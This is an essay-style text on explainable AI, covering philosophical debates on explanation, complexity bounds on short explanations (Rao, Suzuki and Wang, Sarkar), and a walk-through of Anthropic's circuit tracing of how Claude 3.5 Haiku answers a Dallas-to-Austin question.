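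Another way to explain a whole model is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Páez says surrogates are always false, and he quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model.

An example from Erasmus and colleagues suggests that this is too strong. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, so that −3 gives 3. Two hidden units are enough. One passes on x when x is positive, the other passes on −x when that is positive, and the output adds the two. This behaviour is so simple that "It returns the absolute value" describes it exactly for every input, without mentioning any weights. Nobody has a short and exact description of the mammogram classifier, and for complex behaviour there are proven limits on how short an accurate description can be.

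### Can anyone check the weights?

Páez's point about verification would be the most serious objection if it were correct, because then no one could know that the list is true. He says that we have no direct access to the hidden layers, and that many different parameter settings can fit the same data equally well. A model is *identifiable* if enough training data would rule out all settings but one, and neural networks usually aren't identifiable.

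The second part is easy to confirm with the digit network. Swapping hidden units 4 and 17, along with all their weights, leaves the output the same for every picture. There are about 2.65 × 10³² ways to order 30 hidden units, and nobody could tell from any amount of data which order a particular network has.

But this is a limit on working out the weights from the data. The organisation that trained the network can read the weights from a file, so Páez's objection fails for anyone who has that file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite premise to Páez, that researchers know the weights and the architecture, can compute the output for any input, and can intervene anywhere in the network, yet, strangely, still don't understand it.

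It holds for everyone else. CK had no way to see how D&B calculated her score, and a person who only sends pictures to a network over the internet can't tell which of many equivalent networks is answering. An auditor is somewhere in between. If a company gives her a file, she can check that it produces the same outputs as the deployed system on her test pictures, but a different network might pass the same test, so she needs to see the file the deployed system runs on.

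A version of the problem also arises at a lower resolution, even for people with full access to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same algorithmic task and proposed two mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other. Researchers who know every weight can still disagree about which procedure the weights carry out.

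### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues say that when an explanation is too hard to understand, as a list of 11 million weights would be for a doctor, someone needs to interpret it. Interpreting an explanation means using it to produce a more understandable one. They classify interpretations in three ways.

| Question | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the explanation changes? | Total: the explanans, the explanandum and the step between them all change, as when someone replaces an unexplained variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout. | Partial: some of it stays the same, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same result from the same premises. |
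| How much behaviour does the new explanation cover? | Global: as much as the old one. | Local: only a subset, such as the pull between the Earth and each planet instead of between every pair of planets. |
| How does the new explanation relate to the old one? | Approximate: it gives similar results. | Exact (they say "isomorphic"): it has the same structure in a more familiar form. |

Many methods combine these. To explain why the system called one mammogram dense, a researcher can fit a simple linear model that imitates the network only for images close to that one. The result is local and approximate, and it might show the doctor roughly which pixels led to the answer. For a global interpretation, researchers often train a decision tree to copy the network's outputs. A tree can approximate the network as closely as they like, but trees that copy useful networks tend to be very large.

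An exact interpretation may not help everyone either. Someone can understand a sentence in English but not its exact equivalent in Hungarian. So whether an interpretation succeeds depends on the recipient, as Erasmus and colleagues accept.

In the five-place sentence, a local interpretation narrows E, and an approximate one is less faithful. The typology has no separate kind for a change of resolution. For example, "Any input except zero gives a positive output" is true of the absolute-value network, but it groups all the non-zero inputs together. The statement is never wrong, so it isn't an approximation, and nobody could recover the network's outputs from it, so it isn't exact in the typology's sense. The typology is described as preliminary, so a kind for this could presumably be added.

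### Understandable AI

Páez would rather call the field "understandable AI" than "explainable AI". He doesn't expect anyone to find a definition of "explanation" that fits all the methods in use, and he thinks their common purpose is to produce understanding.

He uses "understanding" to mean the ability to use what one knows. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student can say that more CO₂ in the atmosphere causes global warming but has no idea how, so the student knows the cause without understanding the warming. A person who understands a system can say what would happen if something were different, and may be able to repair the system or game it.

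This has the advantage of being testable. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked people to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better at either task than participants who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules did better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. The counterfactual result counts against the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice was willing to accept for CK, although she needed to contest one decision, not predict others.

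Páez recommends surrogates such as short decision trees and lists of rules, because they show how the parts of a model fit together. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he says they only have to be "true enough" for the purpose. The experiment he uses as evidence gives them mixed support, since the rules helped with only one of the two tasks.

Measuring understanding by success is also risky. The horse classifier had learned to look for a copyright tag, but a surrogate that mentions manes and hooves would let people predict its answers very well as long as every test picture of a horse had a tag. They would seem to understand the classifier until someone showed them a picture of a horse without a tag. Páez's definition can handle this case because it includes what-if questions, but only if the tester thinks to ask about the tag.

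### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify who the explanation is for and how detailed it should be. If it is for an engineer with the file and a computer, and the resolution is every weight, then Erasmus and colleagues are right that she has an explanation of the output. A list of every weight is useless to a radiologist with a few minutes per patient, and Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer may understand what a radiologist doesn't. Both sides would give the radiologist a simpler model.

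Erasmus and colleagues still disagree with Páez about whether the simpler model has to be true. They hold that an explanation must accurately map onto the world, but also that every interpretation, including an approximation, produces an explanation. These claims seem hard to reconcile. Páez avoids the problem by not requiring truth. Naming a recipient and a resolution doesn't settle the disagreement, since a description can be true or false at any level of detail.

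Suppose we use a simple rule to predict the system's output, that it calls a mammogram dense when more than half of the breast area is white, and the rule is right for 95 images out of 100. If the explanandum is the general pattern, a doctor can truthfully state the rule with its error rate. Adding the error rate isn't enough when the explanandum is one woman's result, because the rule gives the wrong category for five of the women and may give the right category for the other 95 for a reason unrelated to how the system reached it.

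## Two toy classifiers: why a short explanation loses accuracy as behaviour grows more complex

The white-area rule for mammograms is short, and it gives the wrong category for five images in a hundred. Another rule of the same length might do better, but there are far too many to try. With a small enough system, one can check every possible explanation and measure exactly how much accuracy a short one loses.

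Suppose a system reads three bits and answers yes or no. The eight possible inputs are equally likely. An explanation of the system is a decision tree, which checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf containing an answer. Its length is its number of leaves. Trees are a natural choice here; *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) describes them as the typical example of an interpretable model and studies interpretability in terms of how well simple trees can approximate a system.

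One system answers yes when the first bit is 1, and a tree with two leaves explains it without error. The other system answers yes when the number of ones is odd, a function called parity. For parity, a tree with two leaves is no more accurate than guessing at random.

To see why, take a leaf that the tree reaches after asking about only one or two bits. At least one bit is still unknown, and flipping that bit turns an odd number of ones into an even number. So half of the inputs in the leaf are odd and half are even, and any answer is wrong for half of them. Only a leaf that comes after all three questions is always right, because it covers a single input. If a tree has D of these full-depth leaves, its error is half of the remaining inputs, as a share of all eight:

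error = (8 − D) / 16.

Full-depth leaves come in pairs, since the last question has two answers, and every other leaf covers two, four or eight inputs. This fixes the smallest tree for each D:

- D = 2 leaves six other inputs, which need two leaves (4 + 2), so the tree has four leaves and an error of 37.5%.
- D = 4 leaves four other inputs, which fit in one leaf, so the tree has five leaves and an error of 25%.
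- D = 6 leaves two other inputs, which fit in one leaf, so the tree has seven leaves and an error of 12.5%.
- D = 8 takes eight leaves and has no error.

An explainer can avoid saying anything false by writing "could be either" in the shallow leaves instead of guessing. The last column of the table shows how many inputs get this answer.

| Leaves | Copying the first bit: least error | Parity: least error | Parity: inputs left open if the tree never guesses |
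|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 8 of 8 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 50% | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 37.5% | 6 of 8 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 25% | 4 of 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 12.5% | 2 of 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

Filling a shallow leaf with a guess keeps a definite answer for every input but makes the explanation less faithful. Filling it with "could be either" is true, but lowers the explanation's resolution because it no longer separates the odd inputs from the even ones.

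A short explanation also gives the explainer a choice, like the one the company had when it wrote to the refused applicant. The best five-leaf tree for parity is exact for half of the inputs, and the explainer can choose any of six halves (first bit 0, first bit 1, and so on for the other two bits). All six trees are equally short and accurate.

### Least error and least length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, generalises this trade-off from trees to computer programs. An AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a function g that approximates it. The length of an explanation is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. Rao then defines two quantities for a given system:

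- ε(k), the least error that any explanation of at most k bits can have;
- κ(δ), the least length at which some explanation has an error of at most δ.

If we count leaves instead of bits, parity has ε(5) = 25% and κ(25%) = 5. It also has κ(10%) = 8, because even the best seven-leaf tree is wrong 12.5% of the time.

The two functions contain the same information, because ε(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ). Rao calls this duality. It holds because both inequalities mean that some explanation of at most k bits has an error of at most δ. There are only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most k bits, so one of them has the smallest error, and errors can't approach δ without reaching it.

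A rule that sets both a maximum length and a maximum error can therefore be impossible to follow. If a regulator required an explanation of parity with at most five leaves and at most 10% error, no company could comply.

Rao's lower bound is that ε(k) is above zero whenever k is smaller than K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. An explanation shorter than K(f) with no error would give the same output as f for every input, so its program would be a program for f shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. It follows that κ(0) = K(f), so an explanation that is right about everything is at least as long as the shortest exact description of the system.

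The proof works if "error" means the worst error on any single input. It also works for average error if every input has some chance of occurring. It fails for averages where some inputs never occur, although Rao claims the result there too. If the second and third bits are always 0 in practice, parity gives the same answers as copying the first bit, so two leaves explain every input that occurs. More generally, a system's behaviour on inputs that never occur can be arbitrarily complex without adding to the average error of a short explanation.

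Even where it holds, the bound is weak because it shows only that a too-short explanation is wrong somewhere, not how often. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. That conclusion holds only if the error becomes substantial as a system gets more complex, which the lower bound doesn't show.

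A complex system can have a short explanation that is very accurate. Suppose a system reads 40 bits and outputs a copy of the first, except on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, where it outputs the opposite bit. Its shortest exact description is about 31,000 bits long because it must specify the exceptions. Yet "it copies the first bit" is wrong for fewer than one input in a billion.

A counting argument shows that few systems have a short, accurate explanation. A yes/no system that reads ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such systems. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of at most 100 bits, and each has an error of 25% or less for at most 2⁸³¹ systems. Together they can explain at most 2⁹³² systems that well, which is less than one in 10²⁷ of the total. For all the others, every explanation of up to 100 bits is wrong on more than a quarter of the inputs.

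So if one picks systems at random, greater complexity nearly always means a larger error. But engineers train AI systems on tasks that have some structure, so one has to find out case by case how much of a given system's behaviour a short explanation can capture.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the system performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold, and call this a quadrilemma. Each condition has a measure:

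- **A complex environment.** C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from the input x. In a complex environment it is large on average.
- **Good performance.** Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives to the right output. The system performs well if −log₂ Q(y | x) is small.
- **An interpretable explanation.** Nobody has a formula for interpretability, so they use a necessary condition, which is that the explanation must be short. Its length in bits is ℓ.
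- **Complete faithfulness.** A fixed program must be able to calculate the system's output probabilities from the explanation, as precisely as anyone likes.

For every completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on an input x, they prove that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output. If the right side is large and the system performs well, the explanation has to be long.

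The proof turns the explanation into a program that produces the right output, y. A completely faithful explanation gives the probability of every output. From these probabilities, the standard method of Shannon–Fano–Elias coding assigns each output a codeword of about −log₂ Q bits, so likely outputs get short codewords. The explanation, the codeword for y and some fixed decoding instructions are together enough to produce y. Their combined length cannot be less than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the fixed instructions.

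To see what the inequality measures, suppose users ask a system to recite a particular list of 1,000 random digits, and it always gets the list right. Then −log₂ Q is 0, while almost any such list takes about 3,300 bits to describe. A completely faithful explanation has to supply nearly all of those bits, so it must in effect include the digits. Now suppose users ask for 1,000 fresh random digits. A good system gives every list the same probability, so −log₂ Q is about 3,300, and "it picks each digit at random" is completely faithful. The explanation needs to be long only when the system has absorbed something complicated, not whenever its outputs are messy.

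The inequality is uninformative for a single yes/no answer, such as the classification of one mammogram or the refusal of one credit application. A program that prints "yes" or "no" is very short, so C(y | x) is tiny and the inequality holds automatically. It applies most directly to systems that produce long outputs, such as text or images. To apply it to a classifier, one would have to treat a long list of cases as one input and all the answers as one output.

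Suzuki and Wang also discuss which condition existing methods give up. The table follows their account but separates two uses of a surrogate.

| Method | What the recipient gets | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the code and weights | everything needed to recompute the system's behaviour | interpretability |
| SHAP, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output, and heatmaps | numbers about some part of the behaviour | complete faithfulness |
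| Counterfactual explanation | a change in the input that would have changed the output | complete faithfulness |
| A surrogate such as LIME, which fits a simple model near one input, used to explain the original system | an approximation of the original | complete faithfulness |
| A simple surrogate used instead of the original system | a full description of the system now in use | good performance |
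| Using AI only for a simple task, such as returning the input unchanged | a full and short description | a complex environment |

A model's published weights are too long to serve as an explanation. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, very small by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight, so reading it would take 14 years. Suzuki and Wang also address the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, like "01" written out a million times. Any explanation that repetitive would have a short equivalent, and the inequality rules that out.

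They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This doesn't require accepting false explanations, because "completely faithful" in their sense means that an explanation is true and also specifies every detail of the behaviour. The tree that answers "could be either" for half of the inputs isn't completely faithful, but none of its answers is false. An explanation that isn't completely faithful may therefore only omit details, which is compatible with the Court of Justice's requirement that companies explain the procedure "actually applied", or it may be wrong.

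### What happens when the recipient's capacity is fixed

A person's capacity to take in an explanation doesn't grow with the size of the model. Sarkar (2022) bases his argument in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* on this limit. Early research on explanations found that too much information overwhelms people and makes an explanation less useful, and later studies in several settings found the same. If an explanation can contain only so much information, explanations of larger models have to compress more and lose more detail. Pictures can convey more than text, but any one form of explanation still loses more detail as models grow.

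In Rao's terms, the recipient has a fixed k. As long as the shortest exact description of the behaviour fits within k, nothing has to be lost. A recipient who can follow five leaves gets a perfect explanation of copying the first bit. Once the exact description no longer fits, an explainer who still wants to cover all of the behaviour has two options:

- keep a definite answer for every input and accept that some of the answers are wrong, which lowers faithfulness;
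- say only what is true and leave some cases undistinguished, which lowers resolution.

The resolution of a good explanation can therefore depend on the complexity of the system as well as on who is asking. A driver and an engineer may want different amounts of detail about the same navigation system. The same driver may also have to accept a coarser explanation when the manufacturer replaces a simple route planner with a complicated one.

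A small drop in resolution or faithfulness sometimes makes an explanation short enough to use. The exact description of the 40-bit system with 1,000 exceptions is far too long for that, but the sentence "It copies the first bit, apart from a few exceptions" is true and describes the system almost perfectly. For parity, however, cutting the tree from eight leaves to three makes the explanation worse at every step except the one from six to five, and a recipient who can follow only three leaves gets nothing useful.

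### When a complex system still has a short explanation

The parity example seems easy to explain briefly, since "the number of ones is odd" is a complete and exact explanation in six words. A tree needs eight leaves only because each of its tests can check just one bit. If the tree could also test whether the number of ones is odd, it would need two leaves.

The gap grows much larger for longer inputs. With 20 bits, an exact tree for parity has 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree with 1,000 leaves is still wrong at least 49.9% of the time. The six-word explanation stays the same. Parity is also simple by Rao's own measure, Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can count ones. It looks complex only when described through questions about single bits.

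Rao points to a theorem that limits how much the vocabulary can matter. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. For very complex systems, that number is negligible. But the theorem doesn't cover single-bit trees, because they are not a general-purpose language. A person's capacity may also be smaller than the translator. Someone who has never heard of odd numbers has to learn what they are before the six words are useful.

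The vocabulary must therefore be familiar to the recipient or easy to learn. Otherwise every system would have a short explanation, because one could always invent a word for exactly what it does. Finding variables that people can understand and that also allow a short description of the behaviour is a separate, difficult problem.

The size of a network is also a poor guide to how complex its behaviour is. A list of the weights describes what the network does, so it sets an upper limit on the complexity, but a much shorter description may exist. For example, a network with a billion weights could do nothing except copy the first bit. Sarkar measures complexity by the number of parameters, although he also mentions the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

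His choice makes more sense if the explanandum is the calculation behind a prediction, because a larger network has more steps to leave out. The number of steps doesn't matter if the explanandum is which inputs get which outputs. This fits the earlier argument that complexity alone never stops something from being an explanation. What a recipient can use is a separate question that depends on the length of the best description rather than the size of the network.

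No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher can show that a network's behaviour is simple by finding a short and exact description of it, but failing to find one after years of searching doesn't show that the behaviour is complex. So a company can't use these theorems to prove that its system has no short and accurate explanation, and a regulator usually can't use them to prove that it has one.

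Narrowing the explanandum is often the most practical solution. Suppose a user's input to the parity system begins with 1 and 0. For inputs that share those two bits, the system outputs yes exactly when the third bit is 0. This explanation has two leaves and no error. Rao proves that, for a given explanation length, the least worst-case error near one input is never greater than the least worst-case error over all inputs, because the best explanation for all inputs can also be used for the nearby ones. A narrower explanation helps a refused applicant, who mainly needs to know about cases close to her own.

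A two-leaf explanation like this doesn't help an auditor who wants to know about everyone. Four of them would cover all the inputs to the parity system, but together they have eight leaves again.

The explanandum may also be narrower if it covers only the inputs that occur. Rao shows that a smoothly varying system can be explained by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and listing one output per box. With ten steps per input, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and ten inputs need 10 billion. If the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, only the boxes near that surface are needed. This method gives only an upper limit on the explanation's length. A weighted sum of ten inputs is also smooth, but it can be written with eleven numbers.

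These considerations make explanation look easier than the theorems suggest, but the theorems also understate the difficulty in one respect, because they cover only an explanation's length and not the time it takes to use. A program of a few lines can need billions of steps to produce an answer, far too many for anyone to work through by hand. Suzuki and Wang mention running time as a subject for future work. A limit that included it would be tighter for people than the one they prove.

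### A race that may not need winning

Sarkar thinks explainability is probably a race against complexity, and one that explanations may never win. He predicts an "explainability crisis", when people will want more explanations of AI than anyone can give them, but he thinks this matters less than it seems.

One of his reasons comes from how people explain themselves. An employee who arrives late says that her bus was cancelled and she had to walk. Her manager is satisfied, even though this leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain that morning. Such explanations work because the situation makes clear what the question is about. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models will need new ways to indicate which part of the behaviour they are asking about. In the five-place sentence, that means specifying E more precisely instead of asking for a finer X.

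He also argues that models can be useful before anyone can explain them, and even when they are wrong. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Most uses of technology are also mundane. In interviews and diary studies, people who used media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations, and reading one could take more effort than it was worth. Explanations also cost money to develop and compute.

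The comparison with the employee is only partly persuasive, because the manager can check whether the bus ran and knows enough about how people behave to fill in what the explanation leaves out. Someone who receives a one-line explanation from an AI system often can't do either. The old astronomical theory shows that a wrong model can make good predictions, but astronomers could also explain that model in detail, so it is weak evidence that people can do without explanations.

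The point about mundane uses is stronger, but it only covers those uses. Hardly anyone needs to know why a search engine suggested a word, but CK needed to know why she couldn't have a phone contract. Sarkar accepts that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences. He also notes that larger models tend to be more general, which makes his argument harder to sustain because the same model may serve both mundane and high-stakes uses. He expects customers to choose a cheaper or better-performing model over a more explainable one, so high-stakes uses would have to rely on models produced for the low-stakes market.

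Sarkar suggests avoiding complex models where the risks are too great, building models around concepts that people understand, pressing for explanations through law and protest, and giving users more control over how a system behaves. He doesn't claim that any of these would let explanations keep up with model complexity. A reviewer of an earlier version doubted that they would work, given how explanations had fared so far with much smaller models, and Sarkar prints the comment without disputing it.

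## One answer from a language model, explained at four levels of detail

The three-bit classifiers are so small that anyone can check every possible explanation of them. A language model is too large for that, but researchers have traced how one model arrived at particular answers, and they explain the same answer at several levels of detail.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training data and skipped Texas. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out how it reached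 the answer.

### How researchers trace an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Haiku is a transformer, a network with two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons. A neuron-by-neuron description of the Dallas answer would be hard to read, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things.

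Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a substitute for the MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of units called features. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the model's internal state at one layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one. If y is the real output of the MLP at some layer and ŷ is the substitute's imitation of it, training minimises

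Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + (a penalty for active features),

where the sum runs over all layers. The first term is small when the imitation is accurate. The penalty keeps most features at zero, and the few active ones often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active at any one token.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but this doesn't prove that it works the same way inside. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which matches a curve at one point but becomes less accurate farther from that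 point.

With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. All the influences on a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature and 1 from an error node, three quarters of its input comes from an interpretable feature and the rest from a correction that nobody can interpret. The full network of these influences, from the tokens of the prompt to the possible next tokens, is called an attribution graph.

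Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and links that most influence the answer, directly or through other nodes. It typically cuts nodes by a factor of ten and links by a factor of about 500.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features by hand if they play the same part on this prompt. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The connection to law is irrelevant to the Dallas question, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped this feature with the other Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

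The grouped graph for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In the other, "capital" features activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". Both branches lead to a "say Austin" group. Besides this two-step route, the graph contains the shortcut, which consists of direct links from "Dallas" to the answer.

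### Testing the path through Texas

The graph describes the substitute, and Haiku itself might work differently. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues settled the groups and their labels, then changed the strength of each group inside Haiku.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with words that were not capitals. One branch therefore selects the state, and the other makes the answer a capital.

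They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some of those needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. But the swap shows only that the route through Texas can determine the answer, not how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the memorised link.

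The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The technique holds the values in the earlier layers fixed during an intervention, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say they rely most on how the model's output changes.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on Haiku because they don't have its weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, so other researchers can at least try the method on those.

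### What each version leaves out

The Dallas answer now has four explanations, from the finest to the coarsest.

| Version | What it contains | What the step to this version discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full computation | every number that Haiku calculates on the prompt | nothing |
| Features | the active features, the links between them and the error nodes | whatever the features fail to reproduce, and how attention chose where to look |
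| Grouped features | the Texas branch, the capital branch and the shortcut | the less influential nodes, and the differences between features in a group |
| One sentence | "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" | the capital branch, the shortcut and the strength of every link |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full computation the straightforward explanation. An explanation in terms of features differs from it in more than resolution, because the features belong to a substitute that only partly matches the original model. For the largest Haiku transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged over many texts, so the error on the Dallas prompt could be higher or lower. They also tested a substitute for a smaller research model, without corrections, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. It chose the same next token as the original only half the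 time.

The error nodes at least show where the features fall short. Attention is a more serious gap, because nothing in the graph marks what is missing. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It answered B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The model did that through its attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

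The substitute can also have a different structure from the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute with separate features for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating one another in a chain seven steps long, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer substitute collapses the whole chain into features at the first layer, and the reinforcement disappears. Its graph is shorter and easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if Haiku contains the reinforcing loop.

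Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch by making the same change in a substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. The grouped graph may therefore be more trustworthy than the detailed one they made it from.

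Pruning also makes the graph measurably less complete. The next table shows this for a prompt that a model completes with an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (the default) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by four points, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by twelve, despite removing far fewer nodes. As with the decision trees for parity, the last cuts lower the score sharply, though here the score measures how much of the mechanism the graph accounts for rather than how often it predicts the right answer.

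Grouping comes closest to a pure loss of resolution because it merges several features into one, but a group can contain features that fit it poorly. In a graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one of the features in his group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Labels also lose information. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They caught the mistake because they could check every case, which is possible in arithmetic but not for a feature like "Texas".

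The final sentence leaves out the capital branch, without which Haiku would not have named a capital. It also leaves out a feature that makes "Austin" less likely when "Austin" is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues don't fully understand that feature's role. The tests support the sentence as a description of one route to the answer, but the shortcut makes it false as a description of the only route.

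Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the published cases are successes and a biased sample. For the other three quarters, the researchers still had the full computation but no satisfying coarser version of it.

### A definition that names no recipient

The Dallas study belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a definition of explanation for that field, under which a valid explanation has four properties.

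- It is *model-level*. It explains the neural network, which only turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also has a method for choosing among those tokens and perhaps a search tool. An explanation that relies on the reasoning a chatbot writes down is about the system.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. "It looks up Dallas on a map" might help someone to predict Haiku's answers, but there is no map in there.
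- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It goes step by step from cause to effect with no unexplained gap. A correlation is not enough (ice cream sales go up with the temperature), and neither is a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood).
- It is *falsifiable*, so some possible result would count against it. If Haiku had still answered "Austin" after the California swap, the two-step explanation would have been in trouble.

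The Dallas explanation is clearly model-level and falsifiable. Whether it is ontic is less obvious, since the "Texas" features belong to the substitute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions, adapted from Jacqueline Harding, to decide whether a pattern of activity in a network represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing. The tests on Haiku come close to checking the last two. Suppressing "Texas" or its source changes the answer, and the swap makes Haiku treat Dallas as if it were in California. These results make a good case that something in Haiku represents Texas, even if the 30 million features don't divide up its internal states in the best way.

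The requirement of no gaps is the hardest to meet. Error nodes feed into the graph, but the graph does not explain them, and the fixed attention patterns are also unexplained. A strict reading of the definition would exclude three of the four versions, leaving only the full computation. A more lenient reading requires an unbroken chain only at the chosen level of detail, which the grouped graph can provide.

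The definition doesn't specify how detailed the chain must be and, like Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, doesn't include a recipient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi bring in the recipient only when they turn from valid explanations to the best one, which they say depends on the person's purpose and the concepts she already has. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

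That addition matters for the Dallas sentence, which may score very well if precision means predicting what Haiku will answer when somebody changes the city. But the sentence can't be scored on how well it matches the model's activity layer by layer, because it mentions no layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own measure, explanatory faithfulness, makes this layer-by-layer comparison, and it favours detailed explanations even though their general view leaves room for coarse ones.

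### Is more detail better?

One argument for detail is that a reader can merge features into groups later but can't recover the features from the groups. Another is that what an explanation omits may turn out to be the important part. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, so an auditor who sees only the simplified version of a graph should not be reassured by it.

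Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that more abstract explanations are usually better. He starts from James Woodward's theory of causes, and on this view an explanation needs a generalisation that covers the actual case and at least one case with a different outcome. "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" doesn't qualify, because it covers only what happened. Adding the result of the swap fixes this: "Haiku names the capital of whichever state its features represent, which here was Texas. With California, it would have said Sacramento." This longer version lets the reader work out what Haiku would do in other cases.

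Buijsman then compares the variables that explanations use. One explanation is more abstract than another if the fact it cites follows from the fact the other cites, but not vice versa. In Yablo's pigeon example, "red" is more abstract than "scarlet". Buijsman prefers the more abstract explanation because it usually covers more cases correctly.

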